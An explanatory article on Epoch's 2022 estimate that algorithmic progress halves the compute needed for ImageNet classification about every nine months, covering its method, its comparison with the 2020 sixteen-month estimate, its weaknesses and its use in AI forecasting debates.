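# Epoch's 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress in ImageNet image classifiers

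## What the estimate measures, and the 2020 estimate it revisited

In December 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence, published *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

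The first version of the paper appeared on 10 December 2022 and the fourth in August 2023. Epoch announced the work on its website on 12 December 2022 under a different title, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). "Revisiting" refers to a 2020 measurement by two OpenAI researchers, who found a halving time of 16 months.

Both studies try to separate algorithmic progress from two other causes of better model performance, more training computation and more data. Algorithmic progress means improvement in training methods and model designs that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation or data. Computation and data are fairly easy to count, but algorithmic progress has no natural unit, and researchers have to infer it.

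### Terms and units

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. An annual contest based on it began in 2010, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that more than fifty institutions had taken part. The contest version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. Erdil and Besiroglu score models by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first guess is correct. The 2020 study used the more lenient top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

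*Revisiting algorithmic progress* used ImageNet as a compromise. One of the two researchers, replying to readers of the forum version, called ImageNet-1k a bad benchmark for computer vision. Better benchmarks exist, but they are recent, and nobody has data on how older models perform on them.

Both studies use AlexNet as their baseline. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 contest by a wide margin with this neural network. Its top-1 accuracy is about 63%. Erdil and Besiroglu put its training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model.

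The halving time is how long algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. With a halving time of nine months, a result that needed 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012 would need half as much nine months later and a quarter as much after a year and a half. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference year. If algorithms have become four times as efficient, a training run of 10¹⁸ FLOP achieves what would have required 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the reference year. The doubling time of effective compute therefore equals the halving time of compute requirements.

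A halving every nine months is a gain of about 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses the figure in orders of magnitude. For comparison, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that accompanied the 2020 study, describes Moore's law as a doubling every two years in the computation a dollar buys.

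| Halving or doubling time | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (fast end of the interval) | 8 times | 0.9 | about 1 billion times |
| 9 months (central estimate) | 2.5 times | 0.4 | about 10,000 times |
| 16 months (2020 estimate) | 1.7 times | 0.23 | about 180 times |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4 times | 0.15 | 32 times |
| 25 months (slow end of the interval) | 1.4 times | 0.14 | about 28 times |

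The last column shows how wide the interval is once the gains compound. Algorithms improved more than twice as fast as hardware at the central estimate, and at nearly the same pace as Moore's law at the slow end. The 2020 figure lies well inside the interval, so Erdil and Besiroglu describe the two results as consistent.

### The 2020 estimate: the cost of matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took their approach from classical computer science, where one sorting algorithm is better than another if it sorts the same list in fewer steps. Training a neural network yields only approximate solutions, so they fixed a level of performance and asked how much compute each later design needed to reach it.

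They first trained a copy of AlexNet and took its accuracy, 79.1% by the top-5 measure, as the target. They then trained open-source versions of later networks from scratch, mostly with the suggested settings and with very little tuning. For each network they recorded how many epochs, or full passes through the training images, it took to match AlexNet. The compute follows by multiplication:

compute to reach the target = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

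The number of images per epoch is the same for every network, so it cancels out of the comparison. AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion FLOP per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, according to figures from its developers. Dividing 90 × 0.77 by 4 × 0.39 shows that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell about 44-fold in seven years.

A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 5.5 halvings, or one every 15 months and a little more. Hernandez and Brown give the figure as 16 months. Moore's law would have yielded an 11-fold gain over the same period.

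The networks that held the efficiency record at some point got there by different routes:

| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

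GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute on each image as AlexNet did, but learned so much faster that it needed less compute overall. The ShuffleNets made most of their gain by using less compute per image. Hernandez and Brown credit the overall improvement to a few techniques, including batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network during training), residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers) and sparser connections between the network's units. They ran few experiments to isolate the effect of each.

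The 44-fold figure depends on some details of the procedure. AlexNet had come within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time less than two months longer. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, mattered more. Under the standard schedule, many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully affecting final accuracy.

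Hernandez and Brown also used their result to estimate effective compute. The compute in the largest AI training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and algorithmic efficiency at AlexNet's level had grown 25-fold by 2018. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They considered this calculation more speculative than the rest because it applies a rate from one image task to very different systems. OpenAI compared the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

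Hernandez and Brown suspected that their 44-fold estimate was too low. Their method measures progress only after some model first reaches the target performance, so it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. They gave the example of Go, where simply enlarging an earlier game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Because nobody would pay for such a run, they suggested estimating the compute it would need from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's performance to its compute, size and training data. Erdil and Besiroglu took up this approach two years later.

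### Why the choice of target matters

Erdil and Besiroglu object that such a measurement depends heavily on the target. If the target is easy, an old design can match a new one with somewhat more compute, so the new algorithm appears to have contributed little. The old design may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or may never reach it, and almost all of the improvement then appears to come from algorithms.

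Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old design levels off at 75% accuracy however long it trains, and a new one levels off at 85%. The old design might need five times as much compute as the new one to reach 60%, and several thousand times as much to reach 74%. It can never reach 80%, so the ratio at that target is infinite. The measured improvement from one design to the other therefore depends on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the halving time on ImageNet can vary by around a factor of ten between easy and difficult targets.

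Hernandez and Brown anticipated this problem. They repeated the exercise, in less depth, with the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, as the target. They found a doubling time of 17 months and were surprised that it was so close to the original 16. This only partly answers the objection, because the second measurement starts from ResNet and runs forward to EfficientNet. It doesn't show how much compute AlexNet would have needed to match ResNet-50, and the ratio could become very large in that comparison.

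Rates for other tasks were quite different. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, a 2017 network design, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved about every six months.

### Designs that pay off only at large scale

A second concern comes from computer chess. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguishes software that is simply better from software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two matches between an old and a new chess program to tell them apart. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its day, and the test is how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the test is how much compute the old program needs to win. For example, the new program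 might need only 1% of the old hardware's compute, while the old program might need 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute. The first match measures improvement on the task the old program's developers designed it for. The second also includes the benefit of adaptation to larger machines. Christiano thinks most published rates of software progress fall between the two.

The same effect appears in the theory of algorithms. A method that takes 1,000 × N steps is slower than one that takes N² steps when N is below 1,000, and faster when N is above 1,000. Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar is plausible in machine learning. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. A miniature Vision Transformer, a modern design that does very well at large scale, performed poorly when Karpathy limited it to the old network's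 compute. In the forum discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the two researchers said that techniques for training larger models often do worse than older methods at small scale.

The 2020 measurement tested every network at the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model. Only AlexNet's developers had optimised for that level. When Hernandez and Brown scaled ResNet-50 down to a size better suited to the target, it became 2.1 times as efficient at reaching it.

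Erdil and Besiroglu used developers' published results instead of training their own models. These results show each design at the scale its developers chose, where its advantages are most likely to appear. They also cover a wide range of accuracies, from AlexNet's up to around 90%, so a formula that relates accuracy to compute, data and year can be fitted to all of them instead of relying on a single accuracy target.

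The estimate is observational, based on models that others had already trained rather than on controlled training runs. The nine-month figure therefore includes some of what Christiano wanted to separate out. A design that is efficient only on large computers counts as algorithmic progress, even if it would have been useless on 2012 hardware.

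## How the nine-month figure was calculated

Erdil and Besiroglu recorded the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year of 124 ImageNet models, and fitted a formula to the data. The nine-month figure comes from the ratio of two coefficients in that formula.

### The dataset

The estimate started from an older dataset, which Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) compiled for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They searched the preprint literature for papers on ImageNet and several other benchmarks, then went through the papers by hand for accuracy, number of operations, hardware and training time. For ImageNet they found 166 models in 127 papers, but only 62 of the models had enough information to work out the computation used, and many papers reported nothing about computation.

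Erdil and Besiroglu extended this dataset with at most three of the top models from any one paper. Papers often report a family of variants, and the cap limits how much a single family can influence the fit.

Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations, in which a later team rebuilds an earlier design. They found the reported accuracies unreliable, and a rebuilt model may also benefit from software that didn't exist when the design first appeared, such as better compilers and optimised libraries for graphics processors (GPUs). Hernandez and Brown's measurement had relied on rebuilt models. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out models from neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries out many candidate designs, because they expected accuracy to scale differently for these models.

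### Estimating training compute

Most papers don't report total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it. They used two methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains in detail. One counts the operations in the network:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × epochs × training examples

In a forward pass, the network processes an image and produces a guess. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust the network's weights. For each layer, the backward pass needs one calculation for the layer's weights and another for its inputs, and each takes about as much computation as the forward pass through that layer. The two passes together therefore take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

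For AlexNet, with 0.77 billion operations per image, 90 epochs and 1.28 million images, the formula gives 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimate 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Counting conventions alone can produce a gap of this size, because some tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and Epoch AI counts it as two.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of GPUs × peak speed × utilisation

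Utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak speed that the training run achieves. For example, training OpenAI's Image GPT took about 2,500 GPU-days, and each GPU had a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% utilisation.

Papers seldom report utilisation. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 30% when they had no better information. Epoch AI's guide suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, and Epoch's own tests of image networks on single GPUs found rates between 30% and 75%. If a run achieved 75% but its compute was estimated using 30%, the true compute was 2.5 times the estimate.

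For this reason, the guide recommends counting operations where possible. For the few models that allowed both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7, which equals about seven months of algorithmic progress at one halving every nine months. Random errors in compute also tend to make accuracy look less responsive to compute than it is, which shortens the estimated halving time.

The method used to estimate compute also affects what counts as progress. Erdil and Besiroglu say their approach captures improvements in GPU software, and they give this as one reason their halving time is shorter than the 16 months of the 2020 study. But operation counting leaves these improvements out, because faster software doesn't change the number of operations in a network. The GPU-time method can include them. If real utilisation rose over the years while the assumed rate stayed at 0.3, later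 models used more compute than estimated, and the difference looks like algorithmic progress.

### Accuracy as the product of two curves

Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a straight line would fit it badly. Erdil and Besiroglu used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Their formula multiplies two of these curves, one for compute and one for data:

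accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

ln is the natural logarithm. "Compute" means training compute and "data" means the number of training images, each divided by AlexNet's value. Both logarithms are zero for AlexNet, so its predicted accuracy in 2012 depends only on α₁ and β₁.

| Coefficient | Estimate | Role in the formula | Effect on AlexNet's predicted accuracy of 60.7% |
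|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 0.889 | Height of the compute curve for AlexNet in 2012 | Part of the starting value |
| α_year | 0.159 | Yearly improvement in the use of compute | One year later: 63.4% |
| α_compute | 0.154 | Benefit of more compute | Ten times the compute: 66.4% |
| β₁ | 1.783 | Height of the data curve for AlexNet in 2012 | Part of the starting value |
| β_year | 0.019 | Yearly improvement in the use of data | One year later: 60.8% |
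| β_data | 0.063 | Benefit of more data | Ten times the data: 61.9% |

Each row of the last column changes one thing and leaves the rest as they were for AlexNet in 2012.

Because the formula multiplies the curves, plenty of compute can't make up for a shortage of data, or the reverse. With AlexNet's data in 2012, the data curve is 0.86, so even unlimited compute would not have raised the predicted accuracy above 86%.

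The full formula also includes a random error, since no model's accuracy matches the prediction exactly. The error applies to the log-odds of accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 91% is almost three times as large as a rise from 60% to 61%.

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted a formula consistent with earlier scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had fitted the following law to language models:

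loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became.

The two-curve formula approaches a similar shape when accuracy is high. For large x, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^(−x). Multiplying two such terms and dropping the tiny product at the end leaves

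error rate ≈ e^(−C) + e^(−D) = A / compute^α_compute + B / data^β_data

In this version, A and B shrink every year to represent algorithmic progress. Compute replaces the number of parameters because it gave a better fit. This version also has no equivalent of E, so the predicted error falls to zero with unlimited compute and data. The approximation is poor at low accuracy. For AlexNet, it gives an error rate of 58%, while the full formula gives 39%.

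### What the year term measures

The formula's year term measures whatever made later models more accurate than earlier ones with the same compute and number of images. The formula has no separate terms for individual techniques such as residual connections, Transformers or learning-rate schedules. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for labour and capital.

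This remainder includes new designs and everything else that improved over time. Researchers got better at tuning models for ImageNet in particular. Some used more and better training images, but the formula counts only the number of images. Any drift in the compute estimates is also included in the remainder.

The effects of year and compute can be separated only because researchers in any given year used very different amounts of compute. The amount used also grew from year to year. If everyone had used the same amount in a given year, it would be impossible to tell whether a 2018 model was better because it was newer or because it had more compute.

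Thompson and colleagues had already used a time trend as a stand-in for algorithmic progress. In their regression on 51 ImageNet models, three years of the trend had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, which implies that the compute needed halved about every 11 months. This isn't directly comparable to the nine-month figure because they measured compute for a single pass through the network, not for all of training. They were also unsure how to interpret the trend, since it might apply less at the cutting edge and algorithmic improvement might itself require more computing power.

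Later work examines that last possibility. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that this growth, more than the discovery of new techniques, may explain the steady trend that such estimates attribute to time. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) identifies a separate statistical problem in a later language-model study with a similar year term. It shows that the study's estimate is biased if developers choose how much compute to use based on how good their algorithms are.

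The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, with each year adding the same 0.159 to C. Erdil and Besiroglu considered giving each year its own coefficient to let the rate vary. But they had too few models, most of them from the later years, so the yearly estimates would have been very noisy. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was actually constant.

### Fitting the formula

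Researchers usually fit such a formula by maximum likelihood, choosing the coefficients that make the observed accuracies most probable. Erdil and Besiroglu tried this, but about 5% of their refits on resampled data gave unrealistic values for the data coefficients.

The dataset holds little information about the effect of the number of training images, because more than half of the models trained on exactly the same set. The effect has to be estimated from the remaining models. If a random resample includes few useful ones, very different coefficients can fit the resample about equally well.

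To prevent this, Erdil and Besiroglu gave every coefficient a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data are considered. All the priors are normal distributions centred on zero. The fit then maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior, which is called maximum a posteriori estimation. This amounts to maximum likelihood with a penalty on large coefficients, so a coefficient moves far from zero only if the data support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

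Erdil and Besiroglu chose the width of the priors by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted the formula to all the models but one, predicted the accuracy of the missing one, and repeated this for every model. They kept the widths that gave the best predictions on average. The printed values are 1 for α₁ and β₁ and 0.09 for the year, compute and data coefficients, so the penalty is stricter on the year, compute and data coefficients. In the text, however, they describe the priors on α₁ and β₁ as the narrower ones, which contradicts these values. They describe the priors as fairly wide overall, but the priors were enough to remove the unrealistic results.

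Epoch used the bootstrap to measure uncertainty. It drew 100 new datasets at random from the original, so that some models appeared more than once in a dataset and others not at all, and fitted the formula to each. The spread of the 100 results shows how much the estimates depend on which models happen to be in the dataset.

### From the coefficients to nine months

For AlexNet in 2012, C is 0.889 and D is 1.783, so

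predicted accuracy = σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856 ≈ 0.61

AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%. Now keep its compute and data the same and move the year to 2018. C rises by 6 × 0.159 to 1.843, and D rises by 6 × 0.019 to 1.897:

predicted accuracy = σ(1.843) × σ(1.897) = 0.863 × 0.870 ≈ 0.75

Six years of progress raise the predicted accuracy from 61% to 75% with no additional compute or images. Nearly all of the gain comes from the compute curve. With the data curve left at its 2012 value, the prediction would still be 74%.

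The next step is to express this gain as an amount of compute. The equation for C can be rearranged:

C = α₁ + α_compute × [ln(compute) + (α_year / α_compute) × (year − 2012)]

The expression in square brackets is the logarithm of effective compute. Each year adds 0.159 / 0.154, or about 1.03, to it. Six years add about 6.2, and e^6.2 is roughly 490. A 2012 model would therefore have needed about 490 times AlexNet's compute, or 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, to reach the same point on the compute curve as a 2018 model with AlexNet's compute.

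Effective compute doubles each time its logarithm rises by ln 2, which gives

halving time = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year = 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years

That is 8.1 months, less than the 8.95 months that Erdil and Besiroglu report. They calculated a halving time for each bootstrap resample and took the mean. Because α_year is in the denominator, resamples with slow progress produce very long halving times, which pull the mean up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one resample gives a yearly increase of 0.5 in the logarithm and another gives 1.5. Their halving times are 16.6 and 5.5 months, with a mean of 11.1 months. The halving time calculated from the average increase of 1.0 is only 8.3 months.

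The interval for α_year, 0.028 to 0.212, is also lopsided, extending much further below the central value of 0.159 than above it. The interval for the halving time, 3.55 to 25.4 months, is lopsided in the opposite direction.

The paper also reports that algorithmic innovation expands the effective compute budget by the equivalent of 100.96% each year. This figure is the average of α_year / α_compute across the resamples, and that ratio is a change in a natural logarithm. An annual increase of 1.0096 in the logarithm multiplies effective compute by e^1.0096, or about 2.7, although the percentage is easy to misread as a doubling. The central coefficients give 2.8 times a year and a halving time of 8.95 months gives 2.5 times, so the three estimates roughly agree.

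Elsewhere the paper converts the 16-month estimate from 2020 into compound growth of 68.2% a year. On the logarithmic scale that rate would be 52%, so the 68.2% and the 100.96% are not comparable as printed.

The nine-month figure describes the compute curve alone. Accuracy also depends on the data curve, which rises slightly every year, so the compute needed for a fixed accuracy falls faster than the nine-month figure implies. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that it halves every 7.7 months for a target accuracy of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80% and every 0.7 months for 88%. The halving time drops sharply at 88% because data limits accuracy. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the fitted formula caps accuracy at 86% in 2012 and 87% in 2018, however much compute is used. Close to that cap, a small improvement in the use of data greatly reduces the compute needed.

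## What the fit found and how far it can be trusted

Erdil and Besiroglu also used the fit that produced the nine-month figure to divide the improvement in ImageNet accuracy among better algorithms, more compute and more data. They concluded that algorithms and compute had contributed about equally.

### Dividing the gain among its causes

The formula multiplies two curves, so the benefit of one change depends on what has already changed. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes.

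The step from AlexNet to ResNet50, a 2015 network, is the simplest example because both trained on the same number of images. Suppose that ResNet50 used six times AlexNet's compute, an assumption that comes close to reproducing the published shares. The fitted formula then predicts:

| Compute | Algorithms of 2012 | Algorithms of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| Six times AlexNet's compute | 65.3% | 72.3% |

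If the algorithms change first, they add 8.1 percentage points and the extra compute then adds 3.5. If the compute changes first, it adds 4.6 points and the algorithms then add 7.0. Averaged over the two orders, algorithms contribute about 7.6 points and compute about 4.1, or 65% and 35% of the gain. When the number of images changes too, there are six orders to average over.

These are shares of the improvement the formula predicts, which here is less than 12 points. ResNet50's actual lead over AlexNet was about 14 points, judging by the gains the paper lists for other pairs of models. The paper lists a gain of 23.7 points for this pair, which is inconsistent with the other rows and is probably a misprint.

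Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation for eleven pairs. Three of them show the range:

| Pair | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

ViT-e is a very large Vision Transformer from 2022. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet, and BiT-L is a network that Google trained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains.

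In its announcement, Epoch AI summarised the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This is close to the averages for the three comparisons between AlexNet and the largest models, which are 45%, 42% and 13%. It fits the later period less well. In the six pairs that start from ResNet50 or ResNeXt-101, algorithms account for only 25% to 35% of the gain and data for 21% to 28%. The eleven pairs also reuse the same six models, so they are not independent measurements.

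Algorithms have a smaller share in later years because developers added compute and data faster. The formula gives every year the same algorithmic gain, so the smaller share isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. Measuring gains in log-odds instead of percentage points moved the shares by less than three percentage points.

Researchers have found a similar balance in other areas of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study by Koch and colleagues, who ran old and new optimisation software on old and new computers. The computers had become about 20 times faster, while the software had become about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on harder problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tom Adamczewski found that hardware had been about twice as important as software in computer chess. The comparison with ImageNet is loose, though, because training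 compute also grows when a developer buys more chips or trains for longer.

### Better use of compute or better use of data

Algorithms can improve accuracy by getting more out of each unit of compute (compute-augmenting progress) or more out of each image (data-augmenting progress). In the Shapley calculation, compute-augmenting progress explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the gain as data-augmenting progress. Epoch AI estimated that compute-augmenting progress made up more than 75% of all algorithmic progress.

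The evidence for this split is weaker than the ratios suggest. On the paper's logarithmic scale, algorithms expanded effective data by 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%, and effective compute by 101% a year, with an interval from 25% to 215%. The yearly data coefficient is not statistically significant, so the fit is consistent with algorithms having either no effect or a large effect on the use of data.

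The models trained on extra images are also not well suited to estimating the data coefficients. Their developers usually trained them first on a larger, more varied collection and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k, but the formula treats every extra image as if it were another ImageNet photograph. One of the two researchers said on a forum that they had tried adding a term for this difference, but it didn't work better than the existing formula.

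The advantage of compute-augmenting progress also shrinks over time, from 11-fold between AlexNet and ResNet50 to about 7-fold between AlexNet and ViT-e. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute budgets grew fast enough to reduce the need for such innovations. With constant yearly rates, however, the advantage shrinks because the compute curve flattens as compute grows, so the same gain in efficiency adds less accuracy. The decline therefore isn't separate evidence about what researchers were discovering.

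### How much the accuracy target matters

Erdil and Besiroglu criticised fixed-target measurements like the one from 2020 because the result could vary about tenfold with the target, and they supported this with halving times for five targets. The right-hand column below is a check using their central coefficients. It shows the average halving time implied by the fall between 2012 and 2022 in the compute that the formula requires with ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

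| Target accuracy | Published halving time | Recalculated halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 7.66 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 7.44 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 6.67 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 5.23 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months | none |

Almost all of the spread comes from the last row. The published halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4 between 60% and 84%.

The recalculation gives no halving time at 88% accuracy, because the data curve still caps accuracy at 87.8% in 2022. The required compute is infinite until the cap passes 88% at about the start of 2023, and then it falls extremely fast. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated its halving times, but the recalculation closely matches the other rows, so this cap probably explains the 0.67-month figure. A slightly different coefficient or date would be enough to make the required compute very large instead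 of infinite.

The best models without extra training data had reached about 87% accuracy at the time. The tenfold variation therefore depends on a target just above what anyone had achieved with that data, where the formula is least reliable. The variation is also calculated from the fitted formula, since nobody trained old designs to these targets. The general objection to fixed targets still applies, but these figures give little reason to distrust measurements at targets that most ImageNet models could reach.

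### The gap between nine months and 16

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why their halving time is shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. Their own figures count against this. AlexNet's accuracy is about 63%, and at 60% the published halving time is 7.72 months, less than half of 16. (In making the argument they give AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7, which is its error rate.)

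The other reason is faster GPU software. It barely affects operation counts, so it could matter only for the models whose compute was estimated from GPU time.

Even for those models, the effect is too small to explain the whole difference between the two halving times. Over the seven years of the 2020 study, that difference compounds to a factor of about 17, but a rise in utilisation from the assumed 30% to the maximum of 100% would account for a factor of only 3.3.

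A more plausible reason is that Hernandez and Brown tested later networks at an accuracy their developers had not aimed for, while the 2022 dataset shows each network at the settings its developers chose. The year term in the 2022 formula also includes the effect of other improvements, such as better training images.

The 16-month figure lies inside the 2022 interval, so the two estimates may not really disagree. That 95% interval is rough because it comes from only 100 refits, which means each end depends on the two or three most extreme results. The paper also labels the intervals for the coefficients as 95% in one place and 90% in another.

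### Weaknesses in the data and the formula

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they can draw few firm conclusions from their dataset. Very different coefficients can fit it about equally well, so the bootstrap results are skewed and have more than one peak. This makes ordinary standard errors a poor guide to the uncertainty.

A forum reader asked how far better algorithms and more compute can replace each other. The formula assumes that they can, with one year of progress worth 2.8 times as much compute. It therefore treats the following three models as equal, provided they use the same images and the small yearly change in the data curve is ignored:

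- a 2022 model with a given amount of compute
- a 2021 model with 2.8 times as much
- a 2020 model with 7.9 times as much

If algorithms and compute worked better in combination, the 2021 model would beat the other two. One of the two researchers replied that such an effect must exist but would probably show only at extreme ratios. Developers seldom train a model with far more or far less compute than is usual for its year, so the dataset has almost no cases that could reveal the effect. He warned against using the formula to predict how such unusual models would perform.

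The formula also assumes that unlimited compute and data would produce perfect accuracy. The same researcher estimated that 1% to 2% of ImageNet images have the wrong label, which would make a perfect score impossible. He didn't consider this a serious problem for measuring past progress, but he wouldn't trust the formula far outside the range of the data it was fitted to.

The year term also counts tuning to the benchmark as progress. This is harder to correct for, because tuning can raise ImageNet scores without making a model better at recognising images in general. The researcher pointed to experiments on adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet, and so would count as a step backwards by that measure, but the models did better when adapted to more varied tasks.

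### Would algorithms keep improving without larger training runs?

The near-even split between algorithms and compute started an argument in the forum about proposals to pause AI development. One commenter noted that such proposals usually target only the largest training runs. He argued that researchers find better algorithms mostly through many small experiments, so a pause would barely slow algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply half of all progress, overall progress would then continue at half speed. He concluded that even an indefinite pause would at most double the time to advanced AI.

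Another commenter objected that the split doesn't show what caused the progress. Algorithms improve because researchers spend compute on trial and error, and many ideas can be shown to work only when there is enough compute to test them. Networks with shortcut connections, for example, existed long before ResNet made them famous. On this view, the measured share of compute is a lower bound on its importance, because it leaves out the compute used to find the algorithms. If computers had stopped improving in about 2011, many of the later advances would never have arrived, rather than just arriving at half the speed.

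The first commenter answered that chips would keep getting cheaper and small experiments would continue during a pause on large runs. A third participant thought large experiments probably matter to some extent, since some techniques may work only above a certain size, and wanted a more systematic analysis.

The objection about causes is sound. The formula compares finished models and does not describe how research would respond to a shortage of compute. The doubling also depends on which shares one uses. If algorithms contribute 25% to 35%, as they did in the later pairs, the same arithmetic makes the wait three to four times as long. How much of the useful experimentation needs large runs remains an open question, which the ImageNet data cannot help answer.

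The forum writer johnswentworth (2023) went further than an even split in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*. He argued that Chinchilla, DeepMind's work on balancing model size against training data, must alone have been worth at least a fourfold increase in compute. He added improvements in prompting and fine-tuning, and compared these gains with slower growth in model size. He described this as eyeballing, without a careful analysis of language models.

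A later case gives some support to both sides. Export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better algorithms made up for much of the missing compute. But DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale, and a run of 2.8 million GPU-hours is still large.

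### Use in forecasts of advanced AI

When a forum reader asked what the result implied for artificial general intelligence (AGI), one of the two researchers guessed that progress there would be slower. Besides the tuning problem, he pointed out that researchers can test an idea on ImageNet and adjust it at once, but can't test one directly on AGI. He advised against using point estimates of around one doubling a year to forecast AGI timelines.

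Ajeya Cotra had already made a similar adjustment in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which estimated when enough compute would be available to train transformative AI. Citing the slower feedback, she assumed half the speed implied by the 16-month figure, or one halving every 32 months (about 30% a year). The researcher agreed that some discount was justified but found hers unprincipled.

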